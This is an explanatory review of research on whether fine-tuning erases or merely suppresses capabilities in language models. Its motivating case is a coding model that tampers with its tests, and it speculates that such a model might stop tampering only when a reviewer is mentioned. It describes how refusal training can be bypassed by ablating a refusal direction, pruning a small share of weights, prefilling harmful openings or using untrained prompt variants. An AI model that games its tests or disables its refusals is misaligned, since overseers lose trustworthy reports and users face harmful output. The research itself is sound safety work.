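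When a capability was weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues could often trace g to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the model. In those cases they call g a wrapper.

### Counting one letter by counting another

In the main experiment, a model that can count the letter a has to learn to count b. In some of the training data, there is always one more b than a. The model can then keep its old function, f(d) = the number of a's, and learn only g(n) = n + 1.

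The string "c a b b a b" has two a's and three b's. The shortcut gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is correct. The string "a b a a c" has three a's and one b, so the shortcut gives 4 when the answer is 1. If the training data contains no strings like the second one, the shortcut never produces an error during training, and nothing pushes the model to count b's.

Jain and colleagues tried this on two kinds of model. They built the first with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights, so they knew exactly how the model counted. The second, a transformer with about 3 million parameters, had to learn to count by training on strings from an artificial grammar and questions about those strings.

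For the grammar-trained models, relevance depended on how much the model had practiced the new task, counting b, during pretraining. When 0.1 percent of the counting questions in pretraining were about b, the model answered 27.1 percent of such questions correctly before fine-tuning. When 30 percent were about b, it answered 99.9 percent correctly. "Strongly relevant" therefore means here that the model could already do the new task, which differs slightly from the formal definition.

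The table shows how accurately the model with little practice counted b after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The test strings did not contain the shortcut.

| Share of training strings with the shortcut | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Half | 23.7% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| 80 percent | 8.9% | 85.7% | 99.8% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 1.6% |

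The models in the bottom row scored at least 99.9 percent on test strings that did contain the shortcut. A developer who tested them only on strings like the training data would conclude that they had learned to count b.

At the two higher learning rates, a minority of strings that broke the shortcut was enough to teach most or all of the real task. It was not enough at the lowest rate, partly because the weights could move so little. The optimizer changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 10,000 steps at a rate of one millionth can change a weight by about 0.01 at most. Within that limit, adding one to an existing count is much easier to learn than a new way of counting.

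Training on data where the shortcut always held could also damage an ability that already worked. The model with a lot of practice started at 99.9 percent on b. After 10,000 steps on such data at the middle learning rate, it scored 19.6 percent on strings without the shortcut.

### Finding the old count inside the fine-tuned model

To look for the wrapper, Jain and colleagues searched for neurons whose removal would improve counting a. Setting a weight w to zero changes the loss by roughly −w times the gradient, so removing the weights with the largest product of weight and gradient should lower the loss most. In grammar-trained models fine-tuned on the shortcut at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, while accuracy on b fell.

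Some evidence suggests that the wrapper was real, although such a search selects for this result. At the middle learning rate, the search found a wrapper only in models whose fine-tuning data contained the shortcut. At the lowest rate, it found one regardless of the data, which is consistent with how little those models could change. In a compiled model that had learned the shortcut, removing a single weight raised accuracy on *a* by more than 60 percent. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so it wasn't just repeating a common number.

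Linear probes gave similar evidence. Jain and colleagues trained a probe on each layer's output and could read off the number of a's about as well as in the original model, except when they had combined the middle learning rate with little practice on b. This is expected for a model that uses the shortcut, since its answer is the number of a's plus one. The result is more informative for models fine-tuned without the shortcut, whose task no longer required the number of a's. The probes could often still recover the count from these models, but their accuracy was higher when more of the training data contained the shortcut.

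Another experiment imitated a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. During pretraining, the model learned three symbols for "count". It saw the first with every letter and the other two only with the letter a. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count b, using only the first symbol. Afterward it failed to count a when prompted with that symbol, but a model with enough earlier practice on b still counted a perfectly when prompted with either of the others. This is a very simple case of conditional suppression, because the old behavior stopped only when the prompt used the symbol from the fine-tuning data. Even with that symbol in the prompt, probes could read the number of a's from the middle layers, so the model was still computing an answer it didn't give.

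### Training the old count back in

Jain and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned models on the original task again, which they call reverse fine-tuning. They argue that if the old ability comes back after a few training steps, the first round of fine-tuning can't have changed it much.

Models with a strongly relevant capability could count *a* again after 100 to 1,000 steps, and models with a weakly relevant one needed about 3,000. A model that had originally learned to count *b* took 4,500 steps to learn to count *a*, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Models with a strongly relevant capability therefore needed far fewer steps than this model, but those with a weakly relevant one needed only a third fewer, and they were the models in which pruning had revealed wrappers most clearly.

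In most of these experiments, fine-tuning made the ability to count a's useless but did not aim to remove it. One variant came closer to corrective fine-tuning, in which the model had to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. This model still relearned the correct answer about as quickly as the other fine-tuned models and faster than the comparison models. Probes could again recover the number of a's under most conditions.

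Relearning speed is an imperfect measure, though. Luo and colleagues retrained their grammar models on the deleted rules at different points during fine-tuning and compared them with a model trained from scratch. The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer relearning took, and this slowdown began while probes still showed the old representations almost fully intact. Fine-tuning had kept making the deleted rules less probable, and retraining first had to undo that. The simplest rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. More complex rules came back much faster than from scratch at first, but that advantage had mostly disappeared by the time their representations were gone. So quick relearning is decent evidence that something survived, while slow relearning doesn't prove that it was erased. (Luo and colleagues ran this test with only one random seed.)

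### Suppressing plot twists

For a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues used TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with instructions that list features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist. They pretrained models with 91 million parameters on these stories and then tried to stop them from writing twists, in three ways:

- *Filtering* fine-tuned the model on stories without twists.
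- *Filtering with randomization* also added the instruction to include a twist to some of those stories, so the model learned to ignore it.
- *Filtering with mix and match* replaced the instruction to include foreshadowing with the instruction to include a twist, so the model learned to respond to a request for a twist with foreshadowing.

They then retrained each model on stories that all had twists. As a control, they gave the same training to a model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which was right 92 percent of the time on a test set, judged whether the stories the models wrote contained twists.

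| Attempt to remove twists | Step 0 | Step 30 | Step 300 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, higher learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Randomization, higher rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Mix and match, higher rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, lower learning rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Randomization, lower rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Mix and match, lower rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
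| Control that never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the models quickly recovered the "deleted" capability whichever method had removed it. But several of the models had never stopped writing twists. After filtering alone, 44 or 69 percent of stories still had one before any retraining, and a rise from 69 to 88 percent is only a small recovery. The paper's appendix says the scores dropped close to zero during fine-tuning, which doesn't match these figures.

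Only randomization brought the models down to 12 percent, the same as the control. This is probably the lowest possible score, since the classifier makes mistakes. The fair comparison is therefore between the two randomization rows and the control. In that comparison, the retrained models were ahead at 30 and 300 steps but not at 3,000.

Even this lead may be partly luck. All but one of the 28 percentages in the table are multiples of 1/16, rounded to a whole percent, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. If so, the figures at step 30 mean nine and seven stories with twists, compared with five for the control, and a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 12 points. An error that large would also explain why the mix-and-match scores jump up and down.

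The loss on twist stories, which measures how well a model predicts them, is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps of retraining, the fine-tuned models' loss fell to a level the control never reached. Probes also identified twists in the fine-tuned models almost as well as before, and better than in the control. The probe result shows the models could still recognize a twist, and the loss suggests they had kept much of what they needed to write one. Neither result is strong evidence of how often they would write twists without being asked.

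The test prompts asked for a twist, and randomization, unlike filtering, gave the model examples of that request leading to something else. Similarly, a coding model that sees only honest solutions to ordinary tasks may learn little about what to do when a task strongly invites tampering. Researchers have since retrained models that had learned to cheat, which is closer to reward hacking than children's stories are.

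### When fine-tuning changed the computation

Fine-tuning did sometimes change how the models worked. This is clearest in the compiled models, where Jain and colleagues could see which letters the model attended to. The original program attended only to a's. After fine-tuning without the shortcut at a learning rate of 0.001, the model still attended to a's and could not count b's. At 0.01, it attended to both a's and b's and counted b's correctly 98.8 percent of the time. At 0.1, the original attention pattern broke down, and retraining at a low learning rate no longer restored the old ability.

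Whether the data contained the shortcut mattered as much as the learning rate. When the shortcut always gave the right answer in training, even a learning rate of 0.1 produced a model that got only 0.7 percent of strings without the shortcut right. The shortcut was enough to fit the training data, so training did little to teach the model anything new.

Another compiled model performed better when fine-tuning changed less of it. The model found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and reading one position. It had to learn to read a different position, so sorting was still useful. At a learning rate of 0.0001, fine-tuning kept the sorting step and changed only the reading step, and the model reached 91 percent accuracy without the shortcut. At 0.001, fine-tuning damaged the sorting step, and accuracy was 28.5 percent.

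The grammar-trained models were harder to change permanently than the compiled ones. Even after fine-tuning at the highest learning rate in the table, 0.0001, they could relearn to count "a" at a low learning rate. In models that had been trained to count "b", the highest rate sometimes produced what Jain and colleagues call an inhibitor, a set of neurons that blocks the old count. Removing those neurons partly restored the old count. The two kinds of model used different optimizers, so their learning rates can't be compared directly. Compiled programs may also be easier to break because they have no spare copies of their steps.

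Luo and colleagues measured two timescales that help explain why the learning rate matters so much. If the learning rate were 10 times higher, the behavior would stop 10 times faster, but the representations would decay 100 times faster.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the decay came from continued pressure against the deleted rules. They changed the loss to ignore any wrong token once the model rated it about 3,000 times less likely than its top choice. The deleted rules then stopped becoming rarer, but their representations decayed on the same schedule as before. Weight decay, a common setting that pulls all weights toward zero, could speed up the representations' decay.

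This suggests that a developer could eventually erase an old mechanism by training for longer or with larger steps. But because the erasure would come from random drift, it would presumably also weaken any useful ability that the correction data doesn't exercise.

### From counting to larger models

Counting has one correct answer for each string, and the wrapper only had to add one to that answer, so it's not surprising that a few neurons were enough. When DPO made GPT-2 less toxic, the change was spread across thousands of neurons. The size and location of a wrapper in a counting model are therefore a poor guide to where to look in a large model.

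The lesson about shortcuts seems more likely to carry over, because it depends mostly on the data. Suppose every task in a correction set mentions that a person will review the changes. "Don't tamper if someone will review this" then fits the data as well as "don't tamper", and it may be easier to learn if the model already distinguishes reviewed tasks from unreviewed ones. Adding correction tasks that don't mention review would help, though in the counting experiment the equivalent examples helped much less at a very low learning rate.

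In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-7B, and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models had to track which object was in which box. After reading "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on for seven boxes, they had to complete "Box F contains the". Two of the fine-tuned models, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were much better at this than the original, even though they had been fine-tuned only on arithmetic.

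Prakash and colleagues first looked for the circuit behind the ability, meaning the components that carry it out. They found 72 attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). Some of these heads find the position of the right object in the text, others pass that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to fetch the object's name. They then replaced the output of each remaining attention head with its average and measured how well each model performed with only those 72.

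| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, training small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, training all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored 1 percent or less. So the heads that performed the task in the original model still did most of it after fine-tuning, and in the arithmetic models they did it better than before. Each group of heads also kept its role.

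Prakash and colleagues then copied the outputs of the name-fetching heads from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B into the original model, Llama-7B. This alone raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Llama-7B's later layers could use the copied activations without adjustment, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had created a new internal format for the task.

The continuity is only partial. When the researchers searched Goat-7B and FLoat-7B for circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, roughly the original 72 plus about a hundred more with the same kinds of functions. They left all the MLP layers in place, so their test could not have detected changes in those layers' contribution.

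Fine-tuning may look more disruptive when a model starts out bad at the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to Prakash and colleagues in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They fine-tuned models including Pythia-1.4B on arithmetic, number sequences and similar problems that the models mostly got wrong at first. At each stage of training, they treated the most important 5 percent of the connections between components as the circuit. The components in the circuit stayed much the same, but the connections between them changed at two to three times the rate. The changes were mostly in the middle layers.

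Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning builds a new circuit by rewiring existing parts. The ratio probably overstates the contrast, because if a component belongs to the circuit as long as one of its connections does, connections will tend to enter and leave the circuit faster than components under any kind of training. Still, the two papers fit together reasonably well, since a model that is already decent at a task can improve by strengthening its existing circuit, while a model that is bad at it has to connect its parts in new ways.

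For a coding model that tampers with tests, this might depend on why it tampers. If it can solve the tasks honestly, correction may only need to strengthen the honest method until the model uses it instead, and could leave the mechanism for tampering unchanged. If it tampers because the tasks are too hard, it has no good honest method to strengthen, so training must do more to develop one. Neither paper tested this, since both studied models learning to do something better, not models learning to stop doing something.

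Luo and colleagues ran a smaller test that comes closer than the other experiments to a coding model's habits. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use one style of indentation or string formatting. A preference for one style is more like a disposition than counting is, because the model can write code either way. They again saw the behavior change before the representations did, but only in limited cases.

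## Training chat models to refuse harmful requests

A model that has learned to follow instructions will also follow harmful ones, so developers train chat models further to refuse those. Researchers have studied this correction more than any other in deployed models. Most of the evidence suggests that refusal training adds a way to flag harmful requests but leaves the model able to carry them out. Researchers disagree more about how small the added part is and whether it can be separated from the rest of the model.

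### What the weight change acts on

Jain, Lubana and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the counting experiments, built a toy version of refusal training in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), using a transformer with about 3 million parameters. Each input combines operations with a string of symbols to apply them to, much as a request combines "design" with "bicycle" or "bomb". Often neither half is unsafe by itself (a history of bombs is fine), so the model has to judge the combination. They first trained the model to carry out every operation. Then they trained it to answer unsafe combinations with a single refusal token, using SFT, DPO or unlearning, which here means making the unsafe answer less probable and the refusal more probable.

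Let W be a weight matrix before safety training and ΔW the change training made to it. For an input x, the trained layer computes Wx + ΔWx, the old output plus a new term. Jain and colleagues studied the first MLP matrix in the last two layers. They found that ΔWx was large for unsafe inputs and very small for safe ones, and that it lay mostly in directions that W can't produce. They describe this as projecting unsafe inputs into the null space of the original weights.

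A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows what this means. Suppose the old weights turn (a, b) into (a + b, 0), where b is the model's measure of how unsafe the request is. The experiment measured the *left* null space of the old weights, which contains the output directions they never use. Here that is the second output, since it is always 0. The ordinary null space instead contains the inputs that the weights turn into zero, such as (1, −1). Now suppose safety training adds a ΔW that turns (a, b) into (0, 3b).

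| Input | Old output Wx | Added output ΔWx | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe request (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Unsafe request (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Disguised unsafe request (2, 0.1) | (2.1, 0) | (0, 0.3) | (2.1, 0.3) |

Later layers can use a large second number to trigger a refusal, but the first number is still exactly what the old weights computed. If unsafe inputs had been in the ordinary null space instead, the old weights would have output zero for them, which would be much closer to switching the old computation off.

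In the toy model the separation was only partial, and some of it would arise by chance. The matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs span at most 192 of the 768 dimensions. The remaining dimensions, at least 576, form the left null space, and a random change would put about three quarters of its squared length there. A comparison with a model that received additional ordinary instruction training is better evidence, because that model's weight changes lay less in the left null space. Jain and colleagues saw a similar pattern between Llama-2 7B and its chat version. Meta never released a version with instruction training alone, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of the rest of the chat training.

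They also varied the size of the change, replacing W with W + αΔW. In the example above, the unsafe output becomes (3, 1.5) at α = 0.5 and (3, 6) at α = 2, while the safe output stays at (2, 0). The toy model behaved similarly. As α rose from 0 to above 1, the activations of safe and unsafe inputs moved further apart, and performance on safe inputs hardly changed. SFT had given the weakest protection of the three methods, but raising α above 1 made its model more resistant to jailbreaks.

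Setting α to 0 restores the old model by definition, so the return of unsafe behavior is expected. The results for α above 1 are more informative because they show that scaling up the same weight change can strengthen refusal further without interfering with safe tasks.

The model also kept its full ability to carry out forbidden operations. It had learned two names for some operations, and the safety training used only one of them. After DPO at the higher of two learning rates, its accuracy on forbidden operations was 11.8 percent for ordinary unsafe inputs but 96.1 percent when the input used the other name. ΔW barely responded to these inputs, much as it did with the disguised request in the table. The counting models behaved the same way when a prompt used a symbol that fine-tuning had left out. In both cases, training had suppressed the behavior only for certain inputs.

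### One direction, or several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) tested refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found a direction in the residual stream that separates harmful from harmless requests. Removing it largely stopped refusals in models that had refused nearly every harmful request. The models also refused harmless requests when the direction was added, and one declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

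The intervention did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The models gave harmful answers without any new training, so refusal training can't have erased their ability to write such answers.

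The claim that one direction is *necessary* for refusal is a little too strong. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B complied with 62.9 percent of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), but with only 4.4 percent under its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The model must therefore still have had some other way of producing a safe answer.

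It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues note that it could stand for "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two later results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and showed that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak suppresses the refusal.

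*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examines 11 kinds of refusal, including those over safety, missing abilities and unclear requests. Each kind has its own direction, but steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, offer a possible explanation. They obtained refusal vectors for two models in three ways. The vectors pointed in rather different directions (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42) but acted through circuits that overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more. In three model families, about a tenth of the connections after the steered layer carried 85 percent of a vector's effect. Many directions may therefore activate the same mechanism. This evidence comes from refusals that researchers induced or suppressed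 by steering, though, and a model that refuses without steering could also use other connections.

### Removing a small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for other tasks. After they removed such weights, fewer than 3 percent of the total, the share of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse rose from zero to over 90 percent.

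Wei and colleagues report that the model kept most of its usefulness, meaning that its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent before. That threshold is generous. Three of the tests have two options per question and three have about four, so guessing would score around 37 percent, and a drop from 58 to 50 percent loses more than a third of the model's lead over guessing. They also counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as a success, even if it was confused. A second version of the experiment, which removed a few directions from each weight matrix instead of individual weights, is more convincing. The model failed to refuse 71 percent of harmful requests while its accuracy stayed at 58 percent.

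When the researchers removed the weights most important for refusal without sparing those that other tasks needed, accuracy fell to about 35 percent, no better than guessing. Linear probes on more than half of the attention heads could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95 percent accuracy, but removing the heads with the best probes disabled refusal less effectively than removing selected weights. Much more of the network contains information about harm than is needed only for refusing.

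Wei and colleagues also froze the safety weights and fine-tuned the model on ordinary, harmless instructions, which is known to weaken refusal. After 100 examples, the model failed to refuse 94 percent of harmful requests when no weights were frozen and 89 percent when about two thirds were. They suggest that fine-tuning created new pathways around the old safety mechanism. If so, further training can bypass refusal, a learned behavior, without erasing it. They inferred the new pathways from behavior and did not trace them inside the model.

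### The first few words

Llama-2-7B-Chat begins 96.1 percent of its answers to one set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize." Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that much of safety training consists of making these openings more likely.

They compared the next-token probabilities of chat models with those of their base models (the versions before chat training) at every position in a set of harmful answers. The gap was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. A model can make a whole answer improbable in this way, because

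P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of the answer, given the first token)

If the first factor is 0.001 and the second is 0.9, the answer has a probability of only 0.0009. But if the answer has somehow started, the rest follows with a probability of 0.9. (These numbers are made up.)

Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening words of a response affect whether the rest is harmful. The base Llama-2-7B model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of requests. That fell to 2.1 percent when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". They also gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it went on to produce harmful content 42.1 percent of the time. With 40 tokens, it did so 57.0 percent of the time.

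Both SFT and reinforcement learning encourage this pattern. People rarely write example refusals that start by complying and then stop. In reinforcement learning, once the model's sampled answers all begin with a refusal, few of them show what it would do after a harmful start. Qi and colleagues compare the shortcut to reward hacking because the training signal rewards an opening phrase that doesn't require any deeper change.

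How far refusal extends into an answer depends on how developers train the model. Qi and colleagues extended it with different data, training the chat model to refuse 256 harmful requests, often after part of a harmful answer. The rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent after five supplied tokens, and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent after 40. The model's general quality fell only slightly. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gain from training in stages. Between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, the paper's measure of suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. Even standard DPO therefore had some effect beyond the opening.

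A model that refuses only at the start of an answer may still recognize harm later in it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, the activations at those tokens distinguish harmful from harmless text, and the distinction gets clearer as the answer gets longer. Activations at the answer's ordinary tokens distinguish the two much less clearly. So the information is available to the model, but training hasn't taught the model to act on it partway through an answer.

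### Is there a separate safety part?

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models for a set of directions in the weights specific to refusal and found none. If such a set existed, developers could protect it while fine-tuning a model for something else.

They took the difference between each base model's weights and those of its aligned version, and treated the strongest directions in it as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace. The subspace held about the same share of both updates. Keeping this part preserved more of both the math improvement and the harmful behavior than keeping the part in a random subspace of the same size. When they instead removed this part from an update trained on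 mixed data, math performance and harmfulness fell together. They got similar results with models they had trained only for safety, including models trained with DPO.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions are simply ones along which any training has a large effect. This is a good reason to doubt defenses that filter weight updates. It also fits the pruning result, where the weights most important for refusal were also important for the model's other abilities.

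Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations and found that two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with math prompts. This conflicts less with the single refusal direction than it might seem, because their measure compares the directions along which activations vary most. Two sets of activations can vary along the same hundred directions and still be slightly separated along one of them. Their overlap would be nearly complete, but a probe could still tell them apart perfectly. The result therefore rules out large, separate regions for safe and unsafe content in these models, but not a small signal that later layers use to determine whether the model refuses.

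The training method may also affect whether refusal has a compact mechanism. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse. The first was plain SFT. The second, reasoning-augmented SFT, adds written reasoning about whether a request is harmful before each answer. The third, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), uses preferred and rejected answers, as DPO does, but has no reference model. The researchers then patched activations to find the components that promote or suppress refusal.

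| Model | SFT | Reasoning-augmented SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One late attention head dominates, and it works against refusal | One late MLP layer dominates and promotes refusal | Spread across MLP layers |
| Gemma-2-9B | Spread evenly over the tested components | Uneven, mostly in MLP layers | Spread evenly over the tested components |
| Qwen3-8B | Mostly late MLP layers that promote refusal | Mostly MLP layers, one of which strongly suppresses refusal | Mostly late MLP layers that promote refusal |

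Their behavior also differed. In Gemma, 31.0 percent of harmful requests from one test succeeded after SFT, 7.9 percent after reasoning-augmented SFT and none after ORPO. But the ORPO model also refused 31.6 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 0.8 percent for the reasoning-augmented model.

The exact locations in the table are uncertain. In Gemma, the ranking of components after SFT and ORPO changed considerably when Nguyen and colleagues resampled the prompts. The training data also differed somewhat between methods. ORPO used about 11,000 prompts and the other two used about 20,000, and only reasoning-augmented SFT included reasoning text. The comparison of refusal directions is more dependable. In all three models, the directions from SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented SFT.

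A distributed mechanism can still produce a single direction in the residual stream, as with DPO against toxic text. It may also be hard to change by intervening on any one component. In the SFT version of Gemma, steering a single attention head toward refusal had little effect, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the other heads compensated.

Models also differed in how easily researchers could adjust refusal without damaging other abilities. When researchers pushed the residual stream toward refusal, the SFT version of Gemma scored a stable 53 to 55 percent on a knowledge test, while the SFT version of Llama fell from 35.5 percent to zero at the strongest setting. Pushing toward refusal is a harsher intervention than removing a direction, so these results don't contradict the small losses that Arditi and colleagues measured. But they suggest that a "thin" safety mechanism in one model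 may be hard to separate from useful abilities in another.

### Refusing a request and giving up a habit

Refusal training controls when a chat model uses knowledge that its developers want it to keep. For example, a model that helps a pharmacist check for dangerous drug combinations has much of the knowledge needed to poison a patient. Refusal training was never meant to erase anything, so when researchers disable refusal and harmful answers return, this doesn't mean that erasure failed. The answers come from ordinary instruction-following, which the developers have encouraged throughout.

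The same causal test is more informative for a coding model trained not to tamper with its tests, because nobody asks the model to tamper and its developers want the tendency itself gone. When researchers remove what the correction added, tampering should return if the disposition is still there and not otherwise. A chat model whose refusal is removed should comply with harmful requests in either case, so the experiments on chat models can't show how often corrective training leaves an unwanted disposition behind.

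The two behaviors also begin at different times. A harmful request is usually in the prompt before the model writes anything, so a decision in the first few tokens can determine the whole answer. A coding model may start honestly and turn to the test file only after its third failed attempt. A correction that mostly changes how answers begin would do little to prevent this, and training on complete honest solutions gives the model no examples of stopping after it has started to cheat. Qi and colleagues addressed the same gap for refusal by training on partly harmful answers, and researchers have since tried a related approach, reinforcement learning from partly misaligned answers, on a model that cheats.

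## A planted weight edit that fine-tuning worked around

The refusal experiments had to work backwards from finished chat models because nobody had recorded which weights made them refuse. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) instead edited the weights of five chat models themselves, making the models refuse less or answer more briefly. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data and measured how much of the edit remained. Some models returned to their old behavior even though the edit was still almost entirely there.

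Here, the edited behavior represents an unwanted habit and the later fine-tuning represents a correction, although nobody designed the training data to correct anything.

### Writing a direction into the weights

Glass and colleagues obtained each steering direction from a difference in average activations and scaled it to length one. Call this direction d. Removing it from the residual stream h while the model runs means computing

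h′ = h − d (d · h)

The same subtraction can happen in advance. Each layer adds Wz to the stream, where W is an output matrix and z is what the layer has computed so far. Replacing W with

W′ = W − d dᵀW

removes the part of every output that lies along d. If d is (0, 1) and a layer would have added (3, 2) to the stream, the edited layer adds (3, 0). Multiplying the subtracted term by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the direction without removing it, and adding the term strengthens it.

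To suppress refusal, the researchers used a refusal direction like the one Arditi and colleagues found. They removed it completely from three Llama models and partially from Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, with a different strength in each layer. To shorten answers, they found a direction by comparing prompts with and without an instruction to be brief, then strengthened it in all five models.

### What came back

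For SFT, Glass and colleagues used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They estimate that 0.1 percent of these examples are refusals, which would be about 260. The data contains little that directly discourages short answers. They then tested the models on 100 harmful requests and on 300 questions that asked for a very brief summary.

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, edited | Refusals, edited then SFT | Tokens per answer, original | Tokens, edited | Tokens, edited then SFT |
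|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 82 | 53 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 170 | 85 | 70 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 130 | 76 | 64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 31 | 17 | 27 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 127 | 72 | 128 |

On average, SFT brought the refusal rate back up from 6 to 61 percent. In SOLAR, the edit was probably still preventing some refusals after SFT. The edited model's refusal rate seems to have recovered completely, but the same SFT raised the unedited model's rate from 60 to 79 percent.

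Glass and colleagues conclude that a behavior reverts to the extent that the training data opposes it. This is plausible for refusal, but the brevity results fit less well, since SOLAR lost all of its brevity and Qwen lost most of it on data that hardly opposed short answers. The paper doesn't report how SFT changes answer length in unedited models, so some of the brevity that survived in the Llama models may have come from OpenOrca. A better test would vary the number of refusals in the training data, which the researchers leave for future work.

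They also trained the edited models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model scores the answers. Both edits kept nearly their full effect on average, even though the scoring model penalized harmful answers. But this training used a tenth of the learning rate and fewer than half as many steps, so the researchers warn against attributing the difference in results to the training method.

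### How much of the edit was undone

Let E be the edit (the edited weights minus the original ones) and U the change that fine-tuning then made. The share of the edit that fine-tuning reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

where ⟨U, E⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the products, and ‖E‖² does the same for E with itself. If fine-tuning restored the original weights exactly, U would be −E and the share would be 1. If U had nothing to do with E, the share would be about 0.

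Across all 20 runs, the largest share was 0.79 percent and the average was 0.09 percent. Glass and colleagues also measured how strongly the edited matrices wrote along d. In every run, fine-tuning reversed less than 2 percent of the edit's increase or decrease in that strength. *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, an earlier version of the study for an ICLR 2026 workshop, reports this figure.

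This is unusually direct evidence for an alternate pathway. The edit alone had stopped the refusals, and fine-tuning brought them back while leaving more than 99 percent of the edit in place, so the refusals must depend on something else that fine-tuning changed.

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) reports a similar workaround in DistilBERT, a small language model. After researchers removed the neurons that responded most to place names and retrained the model, neurons in other layers came to represent the concept.

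### The detour may run through the same direction

The "alternate pathway" may still use d, even though the name suggests a new route that avoids it. The model may have learned to write along d again from different inputs, which could take very little weight change.

Suppose 10,000 inputs write along d, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and on harmful prompts each input is +1 or −1. If the signs of weight and input agree in 5,050 cases and disagree in 4,950, most contributions cancel, and the total is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The edit sets all these weights to zero. Fine-tuning then gives each one a weight of just 0.0002, with the sign that matches its input on harmful prompts. Nothing cancels now, and the total is 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2. The new set of weights is 2 percent as large as the old one and has a cosine similarity of only 0.01 with it, but it produces twice the refusal signal. (These numbers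 are invented.)

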